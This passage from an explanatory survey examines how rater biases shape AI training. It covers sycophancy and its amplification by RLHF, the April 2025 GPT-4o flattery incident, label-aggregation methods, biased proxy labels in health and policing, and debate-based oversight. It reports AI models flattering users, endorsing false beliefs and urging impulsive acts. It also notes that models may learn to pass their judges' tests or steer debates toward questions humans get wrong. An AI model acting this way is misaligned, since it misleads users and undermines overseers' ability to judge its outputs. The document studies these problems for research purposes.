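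Shared conditions make the shift harder to measure. If raters work in groups of n and their responses within a group have a correlation of ρ, dividing the number of raters by 1 + (n − 1)ρ gives the equivalent number of independent raters. For example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to only about 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters. The correlation doesn't change the average shift, but a company that treats the 1,000 raters as independent will be far too sure of its estimate.

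Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

- Raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with the time they have spent on distressing material.
- Trained models show the pattern most on prompts about trauma or loneliness and least on neutral questions.
- Models from companies with different raters and working conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
- When a user is in distress, affected models spend more of the answer validating feelings, relative to redirecting the user.
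- When a prompt falls between a safety refusal and emotional support, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models offer support instead of a standard refusal.

Outsiders can look for some of these patterns in finished models, but finding them would not show that stressed raters were the cause. A chatbot would show much the same pattern if its company had told raters to reward extra comfort when a user is upset. The researchers list deliberate design as another possible explanation, but they compare their hypothesis with a rival in which training makes a chatbot equally warm on every subject.

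Only the first prediction is about the raters themselves, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. Public datasets contain the prompt, the two answers and the choice, often with the time. They don't reliably identify the rater and usually leave out workload, breaks and earlier tasks.

If comforting answers win 50% of comparisons in the morning and 60% in the evening, a researcher who can't identify the raters can't tell whether they changed their minds or different people started work. Identities would let the researcher compare each rater's evening choices with their morning ones. But the contractor might send more distressing prompts in the evening, when comfort is the better response, so the researcher would also need logs of who received which tasks. A contractor could avoid both problems by randomly assigning similar comparisons to the start or end of each rater's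 shift.

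## Preference raters who reward agreement

Sycophancy in a chatbot means agreeing with a user's false belief, such as the idea that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. Some researchers also use the word for flattery or unwarranted emotional support, but a comforting answer can still be true. The narrower meaning is easier to test, because researchers can look up whether the belief is false.

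Raters who often choose the answer that agrees with the user may be choosing it because it is correct. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, so it is harder to tell whether raters cause the problem.

### What raters chose in Anthropic's data

The first evidence came from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

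The developers had trained all five assistants with human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked at what that feedback rewarded. They took 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers chose the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to predict the workers' choices from these features. It predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

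With everything else equal, a single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. The workers also favored truthful replies, so agreeing with a user's false belief helped a reply's chances while the inaccuracy hurt them.

The analysis has two weaknesses. GPT-4, rather than a person, judged which reply was more truthful and which matched the user's views. The feature for matching views also covered preferences, so giving a vegetarian recipe to a vegetarian may have counted as a match, though it isn't sycophancy.

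In a more direct test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowd workers chose between a reply that corrected and explained the mistake and a reply that argued for it. The false reply was unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to spot. They couldn't look anything up, and they were judging replies to somebody else. Those who chose the false reply may have been fooled by the argument, like the timed judges in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, rather than pleased by the agreement.

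The reward model used to train Claude 2 had the same weakness. It scored the persuasive falsehood above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model still scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly fitted its feedback to what users said they liked, and more often repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers generated up to 32 replies from an earlier model and kept the highest-scoring one, the replies repeated those mistakes less often. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so the ratings could not have been the only cause.

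### How training enlarges a bias in the ratings

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out mathematically when training on ratings makes a model more sycophantic. They consider a prompt that expresses a false belief and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

The proof starts with the raters. Only a pair with one agreeing and one correcting answer can show which kind they favour. If P is the chance that raters prefer the agreeing answer in such a pair, the bias statistic is the average log-odds over all such pairs:

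B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)).

The pairs come from the answers the model would give before this training. B is zero if raters are indifferent in every pair and positive if they lean towards agreement on average.

The reward gap is the reward model's average score for the agreeing answers minus its average score for the correcting ones. Score differences are log-odds under the Bradley-Terry model, so if the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters perfectly, the reward gap is exactly B.

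Reinforcement learning then reweights the model's answers by the same formula as in the example of the two jokes. With r(y) for the score of answer y and β for 1/λ, the new probability is

π(y) = π_base(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z.

Here π_base(y) is the answer's original probability, and Z is the average of e^(βr) over the original model's answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The larger β is, the harder training pushes towards high scores.

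The last step gives the change in agreement. Let A be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one. Then

change in the share of agreeing answers = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z,

where the covariance, taken over the original model's answers, is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger weights e^(βr). When β is small, the change is roughly β times the covariance between A and the score itself, which has the same sign as the reward gap. A positive B therefore makes a lightly trained model more sycophantic.

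Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every mixed pair, and all answers within a group have the same score. The odds that they prefer it are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the reward gap is ln 1.5, about 0.41. Training multiplies the model's odds of agreement by 1.5^β, which is 7.59 when β = 5. If the model agreed with the false belief 20% of the time before training, its odds were 0.25. After training they are 1.90, so it agrees about 65% of the time.

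| β | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 5 | 7.59 | 65% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 94% |

The covariance formula gives the same result. With the correcting answers' score set to zero, Z is 0.8 + 0.2 × 7.59 = 2.32 and the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (7.59 − 1) = 1.05. Dividing the covariance by Z gives about 0.45, which is the rise from 20% to 65%.

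The increase also depends on how often the model agreed before training. A model that agreed 1% of the time would agree just 7% of the time after training at β = 5, because training can only reweight answers the model already gives.

### Why a majority for agreement may not be enough

Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without producing a positive reward gap. The gap, B, averages log-odds, so a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% win only 1% of the time, perhaps because they endorse something dangerous. Agreement still wins 54% of the comparisons, but B is 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60), or about −0.09, so very light training would reduce agreement.

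Heavier training would undo this protection. At β = 5, the terrible answers have almost disappeared, the ordinary agreeing answers have become more likely as before, and a model that started out agreeing 20% of the time now agrees 63% of the time. The average reward gap predicts the direction of change only when β is small, because at large β the outcome depends on the highest-scoring answers in each group.

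Those top answers can also be truthful. Suppose agreement beats nine in ten corrections 60% of the time, but the other one in ten explains the mistake so well that it beats agreement 90% of the time. Agreement wins 55% of all comparisons and has the higher average score, but at β = 1 agreement's share of answers falls from 20% to 14%, and at β = 5 almost all answers are excellent corrections. A model that can already write a few such corrections could therefore become more truthful even if most raters lean towards agreement.

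The proof also assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any pattern of scores, and training that finds the exact optimum. Real raters may not fit the Bradley-Terry formula at all. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which B is 0.32 but the reward gap is −0.07. They also prove a limit on the damage: if ε is the reward model's average error in predicting choices between agreeing and correcting answers, and all the actual and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the gap is at least

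B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

With a 60–40 preference and δ = 0.1, this guarantees a positive gap only if the average error stays below about 3.6 percentage points, a demanding standard for predicting human choices. The proof also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real reward model applies what it learned from one prompt to others.

### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues then measured reward gaps in three public reward models, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters and trained on human comparisons. They used questions from Sharma's tests in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the assistant's. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate.

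Agreeing answers had a higher average reward score than correcting ones on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, and a lower one on the rest. The share was similar for all three models, so the larger ones were no better in this respect.

Part of the gap may come from style, because answers written to support the user may also sound warmer or more assertive. The researchers did not control for tone or length, and either can sway a reward model by itself. Some prompts also don't clearly involve a false belief, such as one that asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

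The researchers next tested whether the gap predicts how behavior changes. In "best-of-N" selection, a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This needs no further training, and it favors high-scoring answers more strongly as N grows. If a model agreed 20% of the time and every agreeing answer outscored every correction, the selected answer would agree unless all N were corrections. With N = 10, the chance of agreement would be 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%.

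As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had the higher average score and fell on the others. The researchers had measured these score differences on answers from a different model, so the result was not guaranteed. But the same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the answers. The test supports the part of the proof that links scores to behavior. Because Shapira and colleagues did not measure any raters' bias, it doesn't test the link from raters to scores.

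### Newer evidence on raters

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) looked for a bias toward agreement in three datasets of human choices. They had a language model grade how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Chosen replies agreed with the user more than rejected ones on average, but the most common result was a tie. The researchers conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often appears where agreement is appropriate.

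The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, is closer to Shapira's statistic. It gives the share of pairs in which people chose the reply that wrongly agreed with the user, counting only pairs in which the other reply did not.

| Dataset | Who chose | Chosen reply more agreeable, minus less agreeable | Wrongly agreeing reply chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | Crowd workers | +10.6 points | 58% |
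| Chatbot Arena | Visitors comparing chatbots | +8.6 points | 55% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | 50% |

A bias that looks negligible across a whole dataset can still matter on the prompts where it applies. In hh-rlhf, for instance, the chosen reply alone wrongly agreed in 8.8% of pairs, and the rejected reply alone did in 6.4%. The difference is only 2.4 points because in about 85% of pairs either both replies wrongly agreed or neither did. In the remaining pairs, the split was 58–42 in favor of the reply that wrongly agreed, which is close to the 60–40 of the worked example. With β = 5, that split would raise agreement from 20% to about 55%, while the split in Community Alignment would raise it only to 21%.

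These splits are rough because the calculation ignores other differences in the replies' quality and the grader's mistakes affect the results. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had two other language models grade a large sample of the replies from hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena, and the three graders agreed only moderately about which replies were wrongly agreeable.

The difference between datasets suggests that the task influences what people reward. On false claims about morals or relationships, visitors to Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, whereas Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will think the correction is wrong. They have not tested this. Researchers could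 test it by having some people rate answers to their own prompts and others rate the same answers.

Accurate ratings might also teach sycophancy. If most users in a dataset are right, raters who choose correct answers will mostly choose answers that agree with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model could learn from this that agreement in general earns a reward. The fault would then lie in having too few prompts from mistaken users, since the raters made no errors.

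### How much comes from the rating stage

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have blamed ratings too much. They tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. Their three tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, how often it echoed a user's opinion, and how far it protected a user's self-image.

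Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine model-test comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. It lowered sycophancy in four others and left one unchanged. By the end of the previous stage, in which models copy worked examples, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of what it would be after preference training. One of the largest increases, 11.7 points on the opinion test, came in a later stage that rewarded one model for answers a program can verify.

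This is good evidence that ratings did not create most of the sycophancy in these models. It is consistent with the proof, which describes how training changes a tendency the model already has. If the reward favours agreement on a third of prompts and correction on the rest, as in the public reward models, sycophancy should rise on some prompts and fall on others, and the average may barely change. Yang and colleagues also found that the chosen answers in the preference data were more sycophantic than the rejected ones, as measured by a pattern in the models' internal activity.

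Some of the raters' influence may have entered earlier, through the worked-example data, much of which came from larger commercial models that had already been through preference training. A small model that copies a sycophantic chatbot becomes sycophantic too, even if it is never trained on ratings. Yang and colleagues could not trace this because the companies don't publish how they train their models.

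### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI said the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided the model's behavior was unacceptable, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

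OpenAI's short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks that ChatGPT users give to replies. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

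A modest change in weights can make training favor agreement over correction. Suppose the main signal scores agreeing answers 0.5 points lower than corrections, and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 1 point higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings have the rest, agreeing answers score 0.2 points lower overall. If the main signal's share falls to 60%, they score 0.1 points higher. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's accounts don't give the real ones.

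OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. None of the required tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well, and the company decided to release it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks. If users reward agreement, the sycophancy that these marks helped to create will also raise the model's score in the trial.

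OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish results from retraining the model without the thumbs data. The episode is therefore consistent with the proof but can't show how much of the change came from users' ratings. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a forum post, quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

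A later experiment suggests why users might have liked the update. The Korean site Prism Agenda reports that Braden Hall and William Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. People whose chatbot affirmed their views enjoyed it more and were keener to use it again. Those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer replies. A popular chatbot with its default settings had much the same effect as the affirming one. A thumbs-up at the end of a conversation probably records enjoyment better than learning.

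### Sycophancy in newer models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 chatbots, including several released in 2026, on 3,298 messages that an AI model had written to get a chatbot to endorse a false or distorted claim. They then repeated the test with a one-paragraph profile of the user before each message, like one a chatbot with a memory might have. The table shows how often some of the models wrongly agreed.

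| Model | No profile | With the user's profile |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | under 1% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 46% |
| Grok-4 | 42% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 50% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than their predecessors in the table, so current training methods do not inevitably produce sycophancy. But the profile raised the rate in all 14 models, by 7 points on average. Without the profile, the average rate was 34% when the user seemed hostile to disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it.

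The rates describe behaviour in a stress test rather than in ordinary use. None of the 3,298 messages contained a valid claim, so a chatbot that disagreed with everything would have scored perfectly. Excessive disagreement is a real risk. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more often discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

The ranking also depends on the test. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found sycophantic reasoning about problems that include images more than twice as often in Claude Sonnet 4.6 as in Gemini 3 Flash. But in Meta's test, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly agreed less than 1% of the time without a profile.

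*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) raises the possibility that a model adopts a user's false claim because any new statement in the prompt could sway it, whoever made the statement. If so, some of what these tests count as sycophancy would be a general tendency to accept claims in the prompt, and raters' preference for agreement would not explain it well.

### A penalty for agreement

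Shapira and colleagues propose a correction to the reward. They look for the trained model that stays as close as possible to the ordinary result of RLHF but agrees with false beliefs no more often than the original model did. They prove that there is exactly one such model, and that a developer can reach it by subtracting a fixed amount k from the score of every answer that agrees with the false belief. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) among the original model's agreeing answers, and m₀ the average among its corrections. Then

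k = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀),

or zero if this is negative. In the worked example, k is (1/5) × ln 7.59, or 0.41, which exactly cancels the reward gap. The share of agreeing answers stays at 20%.

The penalty can't bring the share below 20%, because it is designed only to stop training from making sycophancy worse. For models like those Yang and colleagues tested, which were already highly sycophantic before preference training, it would leave most of the problem in place. A larger penalty would reduce agreement further but move the model further from the ordinary result.

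Calculating a separate k for every prompt would take too much computation, so a developer would use one value for all prompts that express a false belief. That value would overcorrect on some prompts and undercorrect on others. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found that best-of-N selection then produced less sycophancy.

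The method depends on a program that can reliably detect agreement. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can endorse it implicitly, for example by drafting a letter based on the user's false premise. Suppose the detector misses one in ten of the agreeing answers in the worked example. At β = 5, the penalty offsets the boost for the answers it catches, but the missed ones still get the full boost of 7.59. They grow from 2% of all answers to about 13%, and total agreement rises from 20% to 29%. A developer who measured progress with the same detector would see agreement fall from 18% to 16%.

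The detector must also determine whether the user is wrong, or the model will be penalized for agreeing with users who are right. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built checks both the claim and the reply. On 299 replies that people had also judged, it flagged all 131 cases of wrongful agreement. It also flagged 24 of the 168 acceptable replies, so using it as a penalty would have lowered the reward for one acceptable reply in seven.

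## Attempts to correct for the people who made the labels

A developer who knew how often each annotator calls an abusive post harmless could correct for those errors when combining the annotators' labels. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate such error rates even when nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene developed the method for patient records, but it became a standard tool for crowd labels.

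### Error rates from agreement

The method assumes that every item has a true label and that every annotator has a fixed chance of giving each answer to items of each kind. Stan's *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a chapter from the manual of a statistics program, sets out the formula. Let π_k be the share of items whose true label is k, and θ_jk(y) the chance that annotator j answers y when the true label is k. The probability of the answers y₁, y₂ and so on to one item is then

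Σ_k π_k × θ_1k(y₁) × θ_2k(y₂) × …

Multiplying the chances together is valid only if the annotators err independently of one another once the true label is fixed. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the key assumption. A program searches for the values that make the observed answers most likely. It starts with a guess at the labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each annotator's error rates. It then uses those rates to improve the labels, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

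In a simple case that can be worked out by hand, two labels are equally common and each annotator is equally accurate on both. Two annotators with accuracies p and q agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If we define an annotator's skill as 2p − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy, then twice the agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of the two skills.

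Suppose A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. The three products are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. A's skill squared is 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, so A's skill is 0.8 and A's accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 60% for C. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) reports that, under mild conditions, three annotators are also enough in the general case if they label enough of the same items.

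Using these rates can overturn a majority vote. If A calls a post abusive and B and C call it harmless, the odds that it is abusive are 9 to 4 × 1.5, or 9 to 6. The post is therefore 60% likely to be abusive, though a majority vote would have labeled it harmless.

A second solution, with skills of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.2, fits the same agreement rates equally well. In that solution, A is right only 10% of the time and every label is reversed. Stan's manual suggests starting from an assumption that favours annotators who do better than chance. This is usually reasonable, but it doesn't come from the data.

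### When annotators share an error

Suppose three annotators don't know African American English and label tweets by whether they contain certain words. This rule gives the right label for 80% of tweets, and each annotator independently applies it correctly 95% of the time, so each labels 77% of tweets correctly (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05). A fourth annotator speaks the dialect, judges tweets by their meaning and labels 95% correctly.

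Any two of the first three agree on 90.5% of tweets, while the fourth agrees with each of them on only 74.3%. Dawid and Skene's method gives the following estimates from these figures.

| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three who go by the words | 77% | 95% |
| The speaker of the dialect | 95% | 77% |

The method wrongly treats the word rule as the truth and rates all the labelers by how well they follow it. More tweets would not reveal the error, because the wrong model fits the answers perfectly. The method does worst when the first three labelers agree and the dialect speaker disagrees. It then assigns a 99.95% probability to the majority's label, which is right only 17% of the time.

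*Crowd & Prejudice* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion about incentives. If workers share a prejudice and a scheme scores their answers only against one another's, there is always a stable outcome in which everyone reports the prejudice, including those who know better. A few items with known answers are generally enough to remove that outcome. The blood cell study used such items to recalibrate, and asking drivers their race could provide a similar check on the Texas records.

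Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested Dawid and Skene's method on nine language models whose errors were strongly correlated. The models labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, the answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. A majority vote of the models was right 72.0% of the time, and Dawid and Skene's method 70.7%. On a different reasoning task, the method did slightly better than the majority vote, at 89.5% against 88.7%. When all nine models agreed on a sentence pair, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

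Newer methods drop the independence assumption. *JABER* (2026) describes CARE, which separates an item's quality from influences shared by several AI judges, and proposes another method that estimates whether an existing label is correct and whether a lasting shared bias is present. Kohli cites a reduction of up to 25% in errors from CARE but expects CARE to face the same limit. With the four annotators above, any such method would need a basis for favoring the dialect speaker's label over the other three, and the pattern of agreement doesn't provide one.

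### Labels that stand in for something else

Some errors come from the process that produced a label, no matter who recorded it. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this process as a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. The diagram separates the outcome people care about, Y*, from the recorded stand-in, Y. For Epic's first sepsis model, Y* was whether a patient had sepsis and Y was whether the hospital billed for it.

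Guerdan and colleagues list five problems. The record may measure the outcome badly, or an earlier decision, such as a treatment, may have changed the outcome. A decision can also determine whether anyone observes the outcome, as when police never learn what unsearched drivers were carrying. As a result, the people whose outcomes are known may be unrepresentative. Something missing from the data may also have influenced both the decision and the outcome.

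They recommend splitting the developer's work into two steps. In the measurement step, the developer states how Y relates to Y* and uses that assumption to estimate Y*. In the prediction step, a model learns to predict the estimate. Testing on fresh records checks only the second step, because the fresh records don't contain Y* either. Developers who skip the first step in effect assume that Y and Y* are the same. Researchers made the same assumption in 66 of the 72 experiments on AI-assisted decisions that Guerdan and colleagues reviewed.

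One way to expose this assumption is the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues. The developer imagines a model that predicts the recorded label perfectly and asks what would still be wrong. With Epic's original label, such a model would still miss the unrecognised cases of sepsis.

*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) uses similar diagrams to study errors that differ between groups. In the simplest case, a label is biased if people with the same true outcome tend to get different labels depending on their group. The paper's example is a model that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The model predicted medical spending as a stand-in for illness, but Black patients had less access to care and so cost less than equally sick white patients.

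Mhasawade and colleagues rebuilt this model on synthetic data that imitate the original records. When the model's inputs left out race, white patients went on to cost more than Black patients with the same score but had fewer chronic conditions. A developer who looked only at spending might add race to close the spending gap. Adding it closed that gap at the score the researchers examined, but widened the gap in chronic conditions.

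"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" checked spending as a label for illness against a second label, the number of chronic conditions each patient had. This check assumed that the second label was unbiased. The number of conditions is a better measure of illness than spending, but it includes only conditions that someone has diagnosed. If Black patients' illnesses went undiagnosed more often, the true gap in illness between Black and white patients was wider than the measured one.

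### When an extra input makes predictions worse

In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) worked out when adding an input to a model improves its predictions of the label, Y, but worsens its predictions of the true outcome, Y*. Let X be the inputs the model already has and Z the new one, and suppose the predictions depend linearly on Z. Adding Z always increases the average squared error for Y* if, among people with the same X, Z is correlated with Y but is either uncorrelated with Y* or correlated with it in the opposite direction.

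Arrest records can meet this condition. Suppose two districts each have 100 people, 50 of whom committed an offence last year. Police arrested 40 of the 50 offenders in the heavily policed district and 10 of the 50 in the other. Offenders have a 60% chance of offending again, everyone else has a 20% chance, and the arrest rates stay the same. The table covers the people who were not arrested last year.

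| | Heavily policed district | Lightly policed district |
|---|---|---|
| People without an arrest | 60 | 90 |
| Of these, offended last year | 10 (17%) | 40 (44%) |
| Will offend this year | 27% | 38% |
| Police will arrest this year | 21% | 8% |

A clean record is stronger evidence that someone does not offend where police catch most offenders. People with clean records in the heavily policed district are therefore less likely to offend than those in the lightly policed district, but more likely to be arrested. A model that predicts arrests from past arrests alone gives both groups the same score. If a developer adds the district as an input, the model predicts arrests more accurately but gives a higher score to the group that is less likely to offend.

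Opposite directions guarantee harm, but they aren't necessary for it. Let c be the weight the model gives Z when it predicts the label, b the weight that would suit the true outcome, and V the average variance of Z among people with the same X. The formula in the paper then implies that adding Z changes the average squared error for the true outcome by

V × c × (c − 2b).

If c is positive, the error grows whenever b is less than half of c. An input that carries information about offending can therefore still make the predictions worse if the model learns to give it more than twice the correct weight.

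Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on 25,918 felony arrest cases from one American county. They had real data on later arrests but had to simulate later offences. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped if they assumed that, for a given age and arrest record, people arrested in heavily policed areas offended less, while including it helped if they assumed that those people offended sufficiently more. The arrest records don't show which assumption is right, because they don't contain the offences that police missed.

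Their second test had a better measure of the outcome. They trained two models to predict medical costs, one with 150 inputs and one with 128, which left out past spending and demographic details. The smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the following year, however many places the care programme had. It also selected more Black patients. The test used the same synthetic dataset as Mhasawade and colleagues, so the two results do not independently confirm each other.

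Extra inputs generally help if the label differs from the truth only by independent random noise, so this is not an argument for small models in general. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues advise developers to find out which situation they are in by collecting the true outcome for at least a small sample of people, even if the sample is too small for training.

### Preferences and mistakes

With ratings, a developer may have no true outcome to collect. A rater who picks one answer over another has either expressed a preference or made a mistake, and both look the same in the data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observed behaviour can distinguish the two without further assumptions.

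They split a person into two parts. The reward R says how much the person values each action in each situation, and the planner p stands for all the person's reasoning, biases included, and turns R into behaviour. An observer who sees the behaviour π has to find a pair for which

p(R) = π.

Any reward at all can satisfy this equation, given a suitable planner. Armstrong and Mindermann let the observer know exactly what the person would do in every situation, so collecting more data can't help. For a rater who always picks the more flattering answer, three of the possible explanations are:

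- The rater has no preferences and picks flattering answers by a fixed habit.
- The rater values precisely the choices they make and never errs.
- The rater hates those choices and always does the opposite of what they want.

These three explanations may seem far-fetched, but a preference for simple explanations would not rule them out if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these contain little else. A realistic explanation must also include the strength of each bias. For instance, it would have to include the fact that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine.

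Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the far-fetched explanations are among the simplest when written in a reasonable programming language. They also conjecture, with informal arguments, that realistic explanations are much more complex. Even if that conjecture is false, a preference for simplicity fails. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so a person's real preferences and their exact opposite are about equally simple. This is the same ambiguity as the reversed solution in Dawid and Skene's method.

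Their example is a game of poker. Alice holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is betting with great confidence. Alice calls, which is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want to win money and have judged from the odds that Bob's hand is weaker, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he holds the unlikely pair.

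Developers need to know why a rater preferred a reply before they can decide whether to train for it. Suppose a rater prefers a reply agreeing that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. The rater may want true answers but believe the myth, in which case a model that serves the rater's wishes should correct the myth. Or the rater may know better and like agreeable chatbots, in which case the choice is a reason to train for agreement.

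Armstrong and Mindermann see some hope of solving the problem. People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. The paper calls these "normative assumptions" and proposes building a minimal set of them into the learning method.

RLHF already corrects for some labeling errors through the Bradley-Terry formula, which assumes that people usually choose what they value more and otherwise err at random. This assumption rules out raters who consistently choose what they value less, but it also treats every systematic mistake as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues, who instead model particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and estimate them together with the preferences. This can work for biases that researchers have thought to include.

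An observer could also use outside evidence, such as what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, or how she reached her decision. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would work in practice but say it would do so only because the observer already assumes a great deal about people. Examining Alice's reasoning also requires knowing what each part of it refers to.

For raters, the simplest test would be to let them look up the fact and choose again. If most then preferred the correction, a developer would have good grounds for treating their first choice as a mistake. This assumes that an informed choice is closer to what a person wants. Few people would dispute that about muscle and fat, but the assumption gives less guidance on how much sympathy to offer someone panicking about a presentation.

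### Assuming a limit on human error

A developer who can't locate people's errors might still be able to limit the damage. Geoffrey Irving takes this approach in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a UK AI Security Institute post about debate. Debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. One AI argues for a claim, another attacks it, and people answer only the small questions on which the argument rests.

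The post assumes that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. It then lets the attacking AI overrule up to that share of the human answers. In theory, the defender can win only with an argument that holds up no matter which of the answers, up to that share, are wrong. An argument with several separate lines of support might therefore succeed where one that depends on a single doubtful answer would fail.

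It is unclear which questions the error rate ε covers. If people err on 1% of the questions they normally meet, an AI trained to win could steer the debate towards that 1%, and most of the human answers it used would then be wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns of a similar effect in AI-run safety research, where training would shift mistakes towards those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which programs learned to pass their judges' tests, is a small example.

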